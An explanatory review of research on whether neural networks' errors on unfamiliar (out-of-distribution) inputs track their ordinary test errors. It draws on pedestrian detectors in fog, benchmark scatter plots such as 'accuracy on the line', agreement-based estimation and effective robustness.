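# Whether neural networks' out-of-distribution errors track their in-distribution errors

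## What it means for errors on unfamiliar inputs to track errors on ordinary ones

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following hand-written rules. To build one that finds pedestrians, engineers gather photographs in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian, and adjust the many numbers inside the network until its boxes match the drawn ones. They then count its mistakes on other photographs of the same kind. In use, the network also receives different kinds of photographs, such as ones taken in another city or in worse weather, and its error rate on these usually differs. How the two error rates relate is an old question in machine learning, and it matters most where a single mistake can kill, as in a self-driving car.

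An engineer choosing between two pedestrian detectors may know which makes fewer mistakes on clear daytime images, but also needs to know which to trust in fog, or when someone is lying in the road. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured performance in fog in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them, without further training, on scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored each detector by average precision, a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the detector finds more of the people and raises fewer false alarms. The best of the five, YOLO11m, scored 0.639 for people in clear weather, 0.573 in fog and 0.418 at night. Faster R-CNN, an older design, scored 0.495, 0.448 and 0.312. The better detector in clear daytime scenes was also better in fog and at night, though its score fell by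 about a third at night.

Choosing the model with the lowest error on familiar data does not always give the best model for unfamiliar data. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) compares detectors trained on one collection of street scenes, CityPersons, and tested on both CityPersons and another collection, Caltech. On CityPersons, the specialized pedestrian detector BGCNet had a miss rate of 8.8%, against 11.2% for the general-purpose Cascade R-CNN. On Caltech the order reversed, with miss rates of 10.2% for BGCNet and 8.8% for Cascade R-CNN. The paper attributes this to designers fitting their detectors too closely to familiar datasets. That explanation is plausible, because adjusting one version of Faster R-CNN for pedestrians cut its miss rate from 24.1% to 15.4% on CityPersons but raised it from 17.6% to 21.1% on Caltech.

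Neither experiment covers the person lying in the road. Such data are scarce. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) describes a dataset for farm vehicles whose makers had to place mannequins between rows of fruit trees. The bounding box around a fallen person is wider than it is tall, unlike the box around almost every pedestrian in ordinary data.

### Training data, test data and distribution shift

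Engineers call the marked photographs the training data. They set some aside before training begins, and these form the held-out test set. Both come from one source, which statisticians describe as a probability distribution P: a rule for how often each input x turns up together with its correct answer y. For a network f, the two error rates are then

- in-distribution (ID) error: the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from P;
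- out-of-distribution (OOD) error: the same probability when (x, y) comes from a different source, Q.

The share of mistakes on the held-out test set is an estimate of the ID error. As Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, point out, a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the training distribution. (For detectors, miss rate or average precision takes the place of a simple share of mistakes.)

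Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Often the place or the time changes. Miller and colleagues trained models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. They also tested models on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at new sites. Sometimes the sensor input degrades. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras and vibrating sensor mounts among the causes. The mix of subgroups may also change while each subgroup stays the same, as when a self-driving car trained mostly on main-road traffic starts driving past schools.

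A cue that worked in training can fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the vehicle-safety engineer Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction zones. A network trained without images of yellow raincoats can learn to use yellow as a cue for road signs. An object may also belong to a class missing from the training data, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls semantic shift. For example, a detector whose only labels are car, bus, truck and person has no label for a horse.

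Theorists classify distribution shifts by what stays constant. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input does not, so a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian at night. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. Under concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the usual mistake is to name the shift without checking that the part assumed to be constant is. Real shifts also mix several changes. The foggy scenes in the experiment by Mahin and colleagues came from a different dataset than the clear ones, so fog was not the only difference.

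### Three meanings of "track"

The claim that OOD errors track ID errors can mean that models keep their ranking, so that a model that beats another on ordinary inputs also beats it on unfamiliar ones. Some recent evidence for this is strong. Across 13 image classifiers in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), the accuracy rankings on clean and corrupted images were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The five detectors in Mahin and colleagues' study also kept their order for detecting people in fog and in snow, though in rain and at night the third- and fourth-place detectors swapped, by less than 0.005. BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN are a counterexample to the claim that models keep their ranking.

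The claim can also be about level, meaning that one can compute the OOD error rate from the ID error rate. The fog results come close to this. All five detectors lost between 9% and 13% of their clear-weather score for people, so anyone who knew the loss for two of them could have forecast the other three fairly well. At night the losses ran from 35% to 49%, so a forecast would have been much rougher. Such a rule holds only for one shift, and the fog losses can't be used to predict the losses at night. Benchmark studies have found many shifts on which the accuracies of very different models fall near a straight line after rescaling, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on this regularity to predict OOD accuracy. The regularity can fail badly, however. When Miller and colleagues trained networks to spot tumors in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital, networks with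 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

The claim that matters most for safety is that the weaknesses behind a network's ordinary mistakes also cause its mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Error rates alone cannot establish this, because they measure only how often a network is wrong. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a person and a model who are both right 90% of the time and may err on the same images or on different ones. If two models with 90% accuracy erred independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) builds on measurements in which real image classifiers overlap significantly more than independence would imply. So different networks share weaknesses, but this does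 not establish whether a single network fails on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons it fails on ordinary ones.

An invented example shows how two detectors' ranking, and even their error levels, can stay the same on unfamiliar inputs while the causes of their errors differ. Detectors A and B are each tested on 1,000 pedestrians in daylight, 200 of them far away. Both find everyone nearby, but A misses 50 of the distant pedestrians and B misses 100. Both are then tested on 1,000 pedestrians in fog, where there are two possible outcomes.

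| | Daylight | Fog, version one | Fog, version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant pedestrians | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| Misses by A | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Misses by B | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Who is missed | distant people | distant people | nearby people in pale clothing |

In both versions A stays ahead of B and each error rate doubles. In version one the fog images contain more people of the kind the detectors already missed. If a detector misses a share m of distant pedestrians, and these make up a share p of the daylight images and q of the fog images, its error goes from pm to qm. The OOD error is therefore q/p times the ID error for every detector, and here q/p is exactly 2. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) uses a similar mixture of easy and hard images, only as an illustration, to show how a linear relation can arise. In version two the misses have a new cause, one that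 caused no errors in daylight. The error rates are the same in both versions, but more training on distant people would fix the fog errors only in version one.

### Rare inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

An image of a person lying in the street on a clear day, in a city that the training data cover, is strictly speaking in distribution, but such scenes are so rare that a sample will probably contain none. Mistakes on inputs this rare are tail errors. Suppose that one image in 100,000 shows such a scene. A training set of 12,424 images, as in Mahin and colleagues' study, would have about an 88% chance of containing no example, and their test set of 3,563 images about a 96% chance. A detector that failed on every such scene would raise its true ID error by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

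Koopman compares the problem of rare events to learning about a lottery from a million purchased tickets. The sample will almost certainly lack the grand prize, which is the outcome people care about. He expects driving to have a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of different rare events whose combined risk is too large to ignore. More data will eventually include a rare event such as a fallen pedestrian, but slowly, because each further hour of fleet driving yields mostly common scenes, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes. However, more data from the same source will never supply out-of-distribution inputs. A company that collects data only on dry days and wet days, for example, will never record a frozen road.

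Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish three cases. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, the conditions in which the maker intends the car to drive. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the network may not learn it from only a handful of training images. A network may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its engineers chose, which is a fault in the model rather than the data.

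Rare inputs are not always difficult. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) sorts city navigation episodes by how unusual they are and, separately, by how badly a model did on them. Only 14.48% of the rare episodes were hard, though that is about three times the share in the whole set (4.92%). Roughly three quarters of the hard episodes were not rare.

### The parts of a driving stack

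A pedestrian detector is one component of a driving stack, the chain of software between a car's sensors and its wheels. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical, modular design. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings, and a localization program places the car on a map. Perception software finds and classifies objects and estimates their speeds, and prediction software forecasts where they will be over the next several seconds. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can test each part separately, so the detector has its own error rate, but that rate is an imperfect guide to how the car will drive. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cautions that detection scores may be only weakly related to planning.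 Missing a pedestrian on a far sidewalk, for example, can lower the score as much as missing one in the car's own lane.

An end-to-end design replaces the chain with a network that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration, and engineers train all of it together. Such a design may have no separate pedestrian detector to score, so a tester has to infer a misperception from how the car moves. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of these systems. The robotaxi company Waymo objects in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that pure end-to-end networks risk failures nobody can explain. Axios observes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favor Waymo, which has a head start. The two designs are closer than the dispute suggests. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe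 AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its own model end to end, but the model also produces explicit objects and road maps, and a separate program checks each path before the car follows it.

### Two answers about severe mistakes

On one view, fatal errors are ordinary errors that happen in worse circumstances. A detector that occasionally misses a dim, half-hidden person nearly always does so harmlessly, because the person is on the sidewalk or the detector finds them in the next video frame. Very rarely, it misses someone ten meters in front of a fast car. If this view is right, engineers can reduce deaths by reducing ordinary errors, and can learn about severe errors from mild ones. The overlap in errors between different networks and the higher failure rate on rare episodes both fit this view. Nebot and Berrio Perez take a related, optimistic view that networks with enough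 fleet data respond properly to unusual pedestrians and construction zones without explicit programming. They concede, however, that imitating human drivers leaves networks weak on rare cases and that developers need a further stage of training on those cases.

The rival view is that severe mistakes come from separate mechanisms that ordinary driving rarely or never triggers. The detector with the yellow-clothing problem could have scored very well on fair-weather streets. Koopman adds that familiar things can combine in unfamiliar ways. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole, but the two call for different driving. If he is right, the average error rate can fall for years while the dangerous failures remain, and engineers must search for them directly. *OODBench* (2026) offers some support from outside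 driving. Among nine models that process images and text, those whose performance dropped most on hard samples were not necessarily those whose performance dropped most on out-of-distribution samples, though nine models is a small number for a correlation.

Both kinds of failure can occur in one system. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested four modular and four end-to-end autopilots in simulated merges, lane changes and intersections, looking at conflicts with other vehicles but not pedestrians. They worked out the tightest gap in traffic that each car could physically use, and then widened it. If failures depended only on difficulty, an autopilot that handled a tight gap would handle every wider one. All eight autopilots failed near the limit in at least two types of scenario, and one of these failure rates was 71.5%. But all four end-to-end autopilots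 also crashed in some easier cases after passing harder ones, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3% in the scenarios where this happened. Among the modular autopilots, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of lane-change tests. Failures near the limit were far more common, but Li and colleagues consider the failures in easier cases more dangerous because a tester who concentrates on the hardest cases has no reason to look for them.

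## Benchmark studies of many models on two test sets

The comparison of five pedestrian detectors in clear weather and fog was a small version of an experiment that researchers have run with thousands of models. Miller and colleagues describe it in three steps:

1. Train many models on data from one source, varying the design of the model, the amount of training data, the length of training and so on.
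2. Test every model on two sets of labeled inputs, one from the training source and one from a different source.
3. Draw a scatter plot with one point per model, placing ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

If the points form a narrow rising band, a new model's ID accuracy is enough to estimate its OOD accuracy, but it is of little help if the points are widely scattered.

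### Rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The narrow band first appeared in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), a study designed to check whether rising scores on image classification tests partly reflected years of tuning against the same test images, as many researchers suspected. The standard tests for almost a decade had been CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection. The researchers built new test sets for both by following the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the old ones, and two of them labeled the images. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in the same period as the originals, paid at least ten online workers per image to judge whether it showed the intended class, and kept 10,000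 images.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Yet the models kept almost the same order, and their new accuracies lay close to a straight line. In percent, the fitted lines were

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Chance cannot explain drops this large, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is about one point either way. Tuning against the old test images is also an unlikely cause. The newest models had benefited most from such tuning, so their advantage should have shrunk on the new images, but slopes above 1 mean that it grew. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. To support this, they built another ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, using only the ones that the most workers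 had accepted. This raised the average acceptance rate from 73% to 93%, and the models' average accuracy went from 11.8 points below the original to 2.1 points above it. The labeling choice therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, though few people would think of it as a distribution shift.

Whether better models declined less on the new images depends on whether one measures the drop in accuracy or the growth in error rate. The best CIFAR-10 network lost only 2.9 points of accuracy (98.4% to 95.5%), while an older method lost 12.5 (85.6% to 73.1%). But the best network's error rate was almost triple its ID rate (4.5%, up from 1.6%), while the older method's was nearly double (26.9%, up from 14.4%).

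### Why the axes use the probit scale

A straight line in plain percentages cannot hold at every accuracy. The CIFAR-10 formula gives a new accuracy of zero for a model with 43% original accuracy, and a negative one below that, although random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time. Researchers therefore rescale both axes using the probit. The probit of an accuracy *a*, written Φ⁻¹(*a*), is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *a*. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The step from 90% to 99% is then about as long as the step from 50% to 85%, which is fitting because the last few mistakes are the hardest to remove.

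Recht and colleagues give a simple model in which this rescaling produces an exact straight line. Suppose that every image has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill *s*, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(*s* − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on the whole set works out to

Φ( (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

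Taking the probit of accuracy cancels the outer Φ and gives a quantity that increases linearly with skill. The same is true for a second test set with its own mean and variance, so probit accuracy on the second set is a linear function of probit accuracy on the first, with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and intercept (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). The line is lower when the second set's images are harder on average, and its slope is smaller when their difficulty varies more.

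They offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Its key assumption is that an image's difficulty is the same for every classifier. It leaves out images that are easy for one network but hard for a better one, and failures that only the new test set can trigger.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues then asked how far the pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations. The models ranged from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbors, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of variation in (rescaled) OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for. An R² of 1 means every point lies on the line.

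| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
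| Computer-drawn objects | The same objects with altered light and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| Wildlife cameras, after training on ImageNet | Cameras at new sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras only | Cameras at new sites | 63 | 0.536 |

The lines were also stable. When Miller and colleagues trained models on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, both accuracies fell, but the models stayed on the same line. Networks tested after each pass through the training data moved up the line as they trained, and changing a model's size or training settings also moved it along the line. R² was 0.99 in each of these experiments. The main exceptions were some models first trained on a different dataset, which could end up above the line.

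They also conjectured that, for shifts like the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, any model trained in the ordinary way will have an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the line. If so, an engineer can improve OOD accuracy on such a shift just by improving ID accuracy.

The wildlife result without ImageNet training, an R² of 0.536, is a loose trend. R² also tends to be high when the models differ greatly in quality, as they did here, because a few points of scatter are small compared with the range of accuracies. That scatter can matter to an engineer, who usually has to choose between two good models. In the experiment by Recht and colleagues, the ImageNet model with the highest original accuracy, 82.9%, got 72.2% on the new images, the same as a model that had started at 82.5%.

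### Shifts on which the line breaks

The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy failed most clearly on the tumor task mentioned earlier, in which models classified small patches of breast tissue. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue, and networks with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital.

Miller and colleagues looked for the cause of this spread. It remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so it was not just due to chance in single runs. Training on ImageNet first did not strengthen the correlation. Making heavy random changes to the training images reduced the spread a good deal but did not remove it. Another possible cause they considered was the similarity of patches from the same slide or hospital, which means that a large test set may hold far fewer independent examples than its size suggests.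 They imitated this with CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few images. OOD accuracy became more variable, especially when the test set consisted of copies. Driving data may have the same problem, since successive video frames from one street are nearly identical.

Gaussian noise was the other striking exception. Adding independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images gave an R² of only 0.44. In real photographs, neighboring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, a pattern summarized by a covariance matrix. Miller and colleagues had proved a theorem for simplified data, which suggested that the linear relationship should hold if the noise had the same covariance as the images. When they tested the same models with such noise, R² rose to 0.93.

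The same models can therefore look predictable or unpredictable depending on a detail of the shift that few people would think to check. No one can reliably predict which shifts will produce a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance, so finding one under fog does not guarantee one under sensor noise. Miller and colleagues found that artificial corruptions gave cleaner linear relationships on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but did not explain the difference.

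### Four patterns across 172 dataset pairs

A handful of exceptions does not show how common exceptions are. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, took a much broader sample. They collected 36 datasets, with subjects from sketches to the back seats of cars, and formed 172 pairs of an ID and an OOD dataset. They took networks of nine designs that had already learned from ImageNet and trained them further on the ID data, which gave more than 31,000 networks. The scatter plots fell into four typical shapes:

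- a rising line, as in the earlier studies;
- a vertical line, where networks with nearly equal ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, had very different OOD accuracies;
- a horizontal line near zero, where every network failed on the OOD data however well it did on the ID data;
- a cloud with no clear trend.

The vertical line, where networks with similar ID scores have different OOD scores, is the most troubling shape for anyone whose model already scores well. Wenzel and colleagues doubt that it arises because the ID test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If it did, the same networks should have ranked highest on every dataset pair, but the order looked largely random.

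They also found that their networks fell almost perfectly on the line for variants of ImageNet, but not for their wider set of shifts. Much of the early evidence came from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which probably made the line look more universal than it is.

Even so, they recommend maximizing ID accuracy. They never saw a falling trend, in which better ID accuracy went with worse OOD accuracy, though other researchers have reported such trends, including on the tumor images. ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measurement they could make on ID data. Averaged over all tasks, the nine designs ranked in the same order on ID and OOD accuracy, apart from ties. The best, DeiT, had an error rate of 10.1% on ID data and 36.4% on OOD data, and the worst, DenseNet169, had 14.5% and 44.3%. This average ranking is useful for choosing a design for many unknown purposes, but much less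 useful for a team with one product and one shift.

Accuracy on a different out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset for the same task predicted OOD accuracy better than in-distribution (ID) accuracy did. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images added little information beyond ID accuracy. If this carries over from classification to detection, a driving company would learn more by testing on real footage of a second city than by testing on footage of the first with artificial fog added.

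### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Drawing the line takes labeled OOD data, and anyone who has those can measure a model's OOD accuracy directly. A company entering a new city usually has plenty of camera footage and few labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, who wrote *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without them. The method uses the agreement between two networks, meaning the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, right or wrong. It works as follows:

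1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on ID inputs and how often on OOD inputs.
2. Plot one point per pair on probit axes and fit a line.
3. If the points lie close to the line, treat it as the line for accuracy too.
4. Insert a network's ID accuracy to get an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

The third step works because the agreement line and the accuracy line nearly coincided wherever the networks' ID and OOD accuracies fell along a line. For CIFAR-10.1, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimated OOD accuracy of 88.6%, and the accuracy line, which is fitted with the true labels, gives 87.9%.

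A refined version of the method, which also uses how often the network agrees with each of the others on OOD inputs, had an average error of 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 on the satellite images. It was off by about 5 points on the tumor and wildlife images, but there the agreement points were also scattered, with an R² of 0.23 for tumors and 0.42 for wildlife. A user would therefore have seen that the estimates might be unreliable before labeling any images, which may be the method's greatest practical value.

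It is not well understood why agreement should mirror accuracy. Baek and colleagues found matching lines only for neural networks, not for older methods such as random forests. The match also requires networks to make different enough mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. If every network in the collection had learned to treat yellow as the mark of a road sign, they would all mistake a person in a yellow raincoat for a sign, and their agreement would make the accuracy estimate too high.

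Something similar happens with foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to a particular task with a little more training. Copies adapted from the same foundation model start out nearly identical and tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares ways of making the copies differ. Starting each copy's final layer from different random numbers brought the accuracy and agreement lines together, but shuffling the training data or giving each copy a different part of it did not. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by about 15% of the true value with random final layers and by 36% to 37% with the other two methods. Agreement was not a reliable guide for foundation models used without further training.

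### Newer models

Most of this evidence is several years old and concerns image classifiers that are now small. The largest recent test of the same idea used language models. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They measured loss instead of accuracy. Loss is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. The loss on a downstream test, L_y, followed the loss on general text, L_x, along a smooth curve:

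L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach, and K and κ are constants fitted to the checkpoints.

As with image classifiers, the design of the model made little difference. Llama and Mamba have quite different internal structures, but versions with about 420 million parameters (adjustable numbers) performed similarly when trained on the same text. Their average test losses were 4.04 and 3.88 after training on educational web pages, and 4.78 and 4.75 after training on a general collection of web pages. All four models had an average loss of about 3.6 on general text, so models with equal scores on general text can still differ on the tests if they were trained on different text.

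This supports the older results only in part, because a predictable loss does not guarantee predictable mistakes. On one set of science questions, Mamba never did better than guessing, even though its loss followed the curve closely. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also had no matched ID and OOD test sets, so they compared every text collection with every test. Language models generally have this problem, because when the training data cover much of the web, it is hard to say which inputs are out of distribution.

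Other recent work mostly assumes the correlation. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) considers it so likely in language models that it subtracts the effect of ID performance before comparing OOD tests. In vision, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) attributes several disagreements between earlier studies to their small collections of models, and it reproduced most of the conflicting findings by using similar collections. This is a reason to distrust any trend based on only a dozen models.

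Large models that process both images and text still lose accuracy on unfamiliar images. In *OODBench*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 86.7% on ordinary images but 74.9% and 58.9% on two out-of-distribution sets. Such drops don't show whether today's best models lie on a common line. Checking that would require a scatter plot of many recent models' accuracies on well-matched test sets.

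### Which inputs fail, and why

A scatter plot of this kind can show that models keep their ranking under a particular shift, and how high their average OOD accuracy will be. Each point is an average over thousands of inputs, so the plot doesn't reveal how a model does on any one of them.

Recht and colleagues had the individual images, but still found it hard to identify what made some of them harder for their models. They knew that the models did worse on images that fewer workers had accepted, and suggested small objects, unusual poses and photographic filters as possible causes. In a small experiment with CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that gave the models the most trouble as on the original ones, so at least some of the models' difficulty was not inherent in the images.

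Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to a model's accuracy on its weakest group of inputs. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data pooled from several sources, such as hospitals, when the link between the source and the correct label changes after training. Training runs with similar worst-group accuracy on ID data varied widely in worst-group accuracy on OOD data. The strength of the shift did predict worst-group OOD accuracy, which suggests testing a model at several known strengths and extrapolating.

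Measuring how a model reaches its answers may reveal differences that accuracy does not. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight models that answer questions about visual scenes. Whenever two models' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, the one whose reasoning steps better matched what was visible lost 4% to 7% less on unfamiliar data. The sample is small, but the result fits the vertical lines that Wenzel and colleagues saw.

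In-distribution (ID) accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one network and found that detection improved with ID accuracy up to a point, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

Very rare failures, such as missing a person lying in the road, do not show up in the plots. With test sets of 2,000 to 10,000 images, each plotted value is uncertain by about one percentage point, far more than such failures add to the error rate.

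## Effective robustness and the role of training data

When most models' OOD accuracy follows their ID accuracy along a line, a model well above the line is worth studying, because something about it helps with unfamiliar inputs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined two quantities that separate such models from models that are simply more accurate:

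- effective robustness = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)), where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x;
- relative robustness = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f), where f′ is the model f after a change meant to make it more robust.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted the trend between ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, ImageNet-V2, as

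logit(β(x)) = 0.9225 × logit(x) − 0.4896

The logit of an accuracy *a* is ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which stretches the ends of the scale much as the probit does. A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has a logit of ln 4, or 1.386. The formula converts this to 0.789, which corresponds to an expected accuracy of 68.8% on ImageNet-V2. Suppose a model scores exactly that, and its engineers then try two changes. The models are invented, but the predictions come from the formula.

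| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Predicted for V2 | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 0 | |
| Version A | 75.0% | 66.0% | 62.8% | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| Version B | 84.0% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 0 | +5.1 |

Version A lies above the line but makes more mistakes than the original on both test sets. Version B has no effective robustness, but it is the best of the three for images like those in ImageNet-V2. Taori and colleagues argue that a useful change should raise both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted test set.

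### Methods meant to make models robust

They computed both for 204 ImageNet models, which they tested in 213 conditions. Most of the conditions were synthetic, meaning that a program had altered existing images, for example by adding noise, blur or artificial fog. Seven were natural shifts, which used unaltered images. These included photographs of objects at odd angles and against odd backgrounds, frames from videos, and ImageNet-V2. For 86 of the models, the developers had used some method intended to increase robustness, such as training on altered images.

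These methods rarely lifted a model above the trend on natural shifts. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny changes calculated to cause mistakes, was a partial exception. On two video tests, which score a model on the worst of several neighboring frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points. But their relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points for one common design. Like version A, they lost less accuracy under the shift but still ended up less accurate.

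Robustness to synthetic changes was also a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Among models other than standard ImageNet models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. Taori and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but one clear difference is that a new set of photographs can change the objects, viewpoint and composition, while blurring a photograph leaves all of these as they were.

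The choice of corruptions matters too. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, color distortions and changes of lighting. Across 21 models, robustness to one corruption had an average correlation of 0.67 with robustness to another in the same category, but only 0.10 with robustness to one in a different category. A model that is robust to blur may therefore do badly under a color shift. Robustness to six corruptions drawn from two categories had an average correlation of 0.70 with robustness on the odd-angle photographs. The correlation rose to 0.76 with one corruption from each of the six categories, and to 0.80 with three from each. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Taori and colleagues, because Laugros and colleagues measured the plain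 drop in accuracy. Still, they suggest that a varied set of artificial corruptions predicts robustness to natural shifts better than a narrow set of the same size.

One natural shift, ImageNet-A, had no single trend line. It consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A company that builds a test set from its current detector's failures could see a similar jump with its next detector, partly because of how it chose the images.

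### What did lift models above the trend

Among the more accurate models, the main ones above the line had trained on far more data than ImageNet's 1.2 million images. On the natural shifts that compare one dataset with another, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. These gains are small for so much data, and not every model trained on more data had one. A network trained on 300 million images from JFT, a private Google collection, had an effective robustness of −0.23.

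More data from the same source did not increase effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained models on only part of the ImageNet images, from half down to one thirty-second, and these models were less accurate but stayed on the line, as with CIFAR-10.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported much larger gains with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP learned to match each image to its own text rather than to the text of other images. To classify a photograph, a user supplies phrases such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the one that fits best. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labels, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts.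 However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than the corresponding standard models except on natural shifts.

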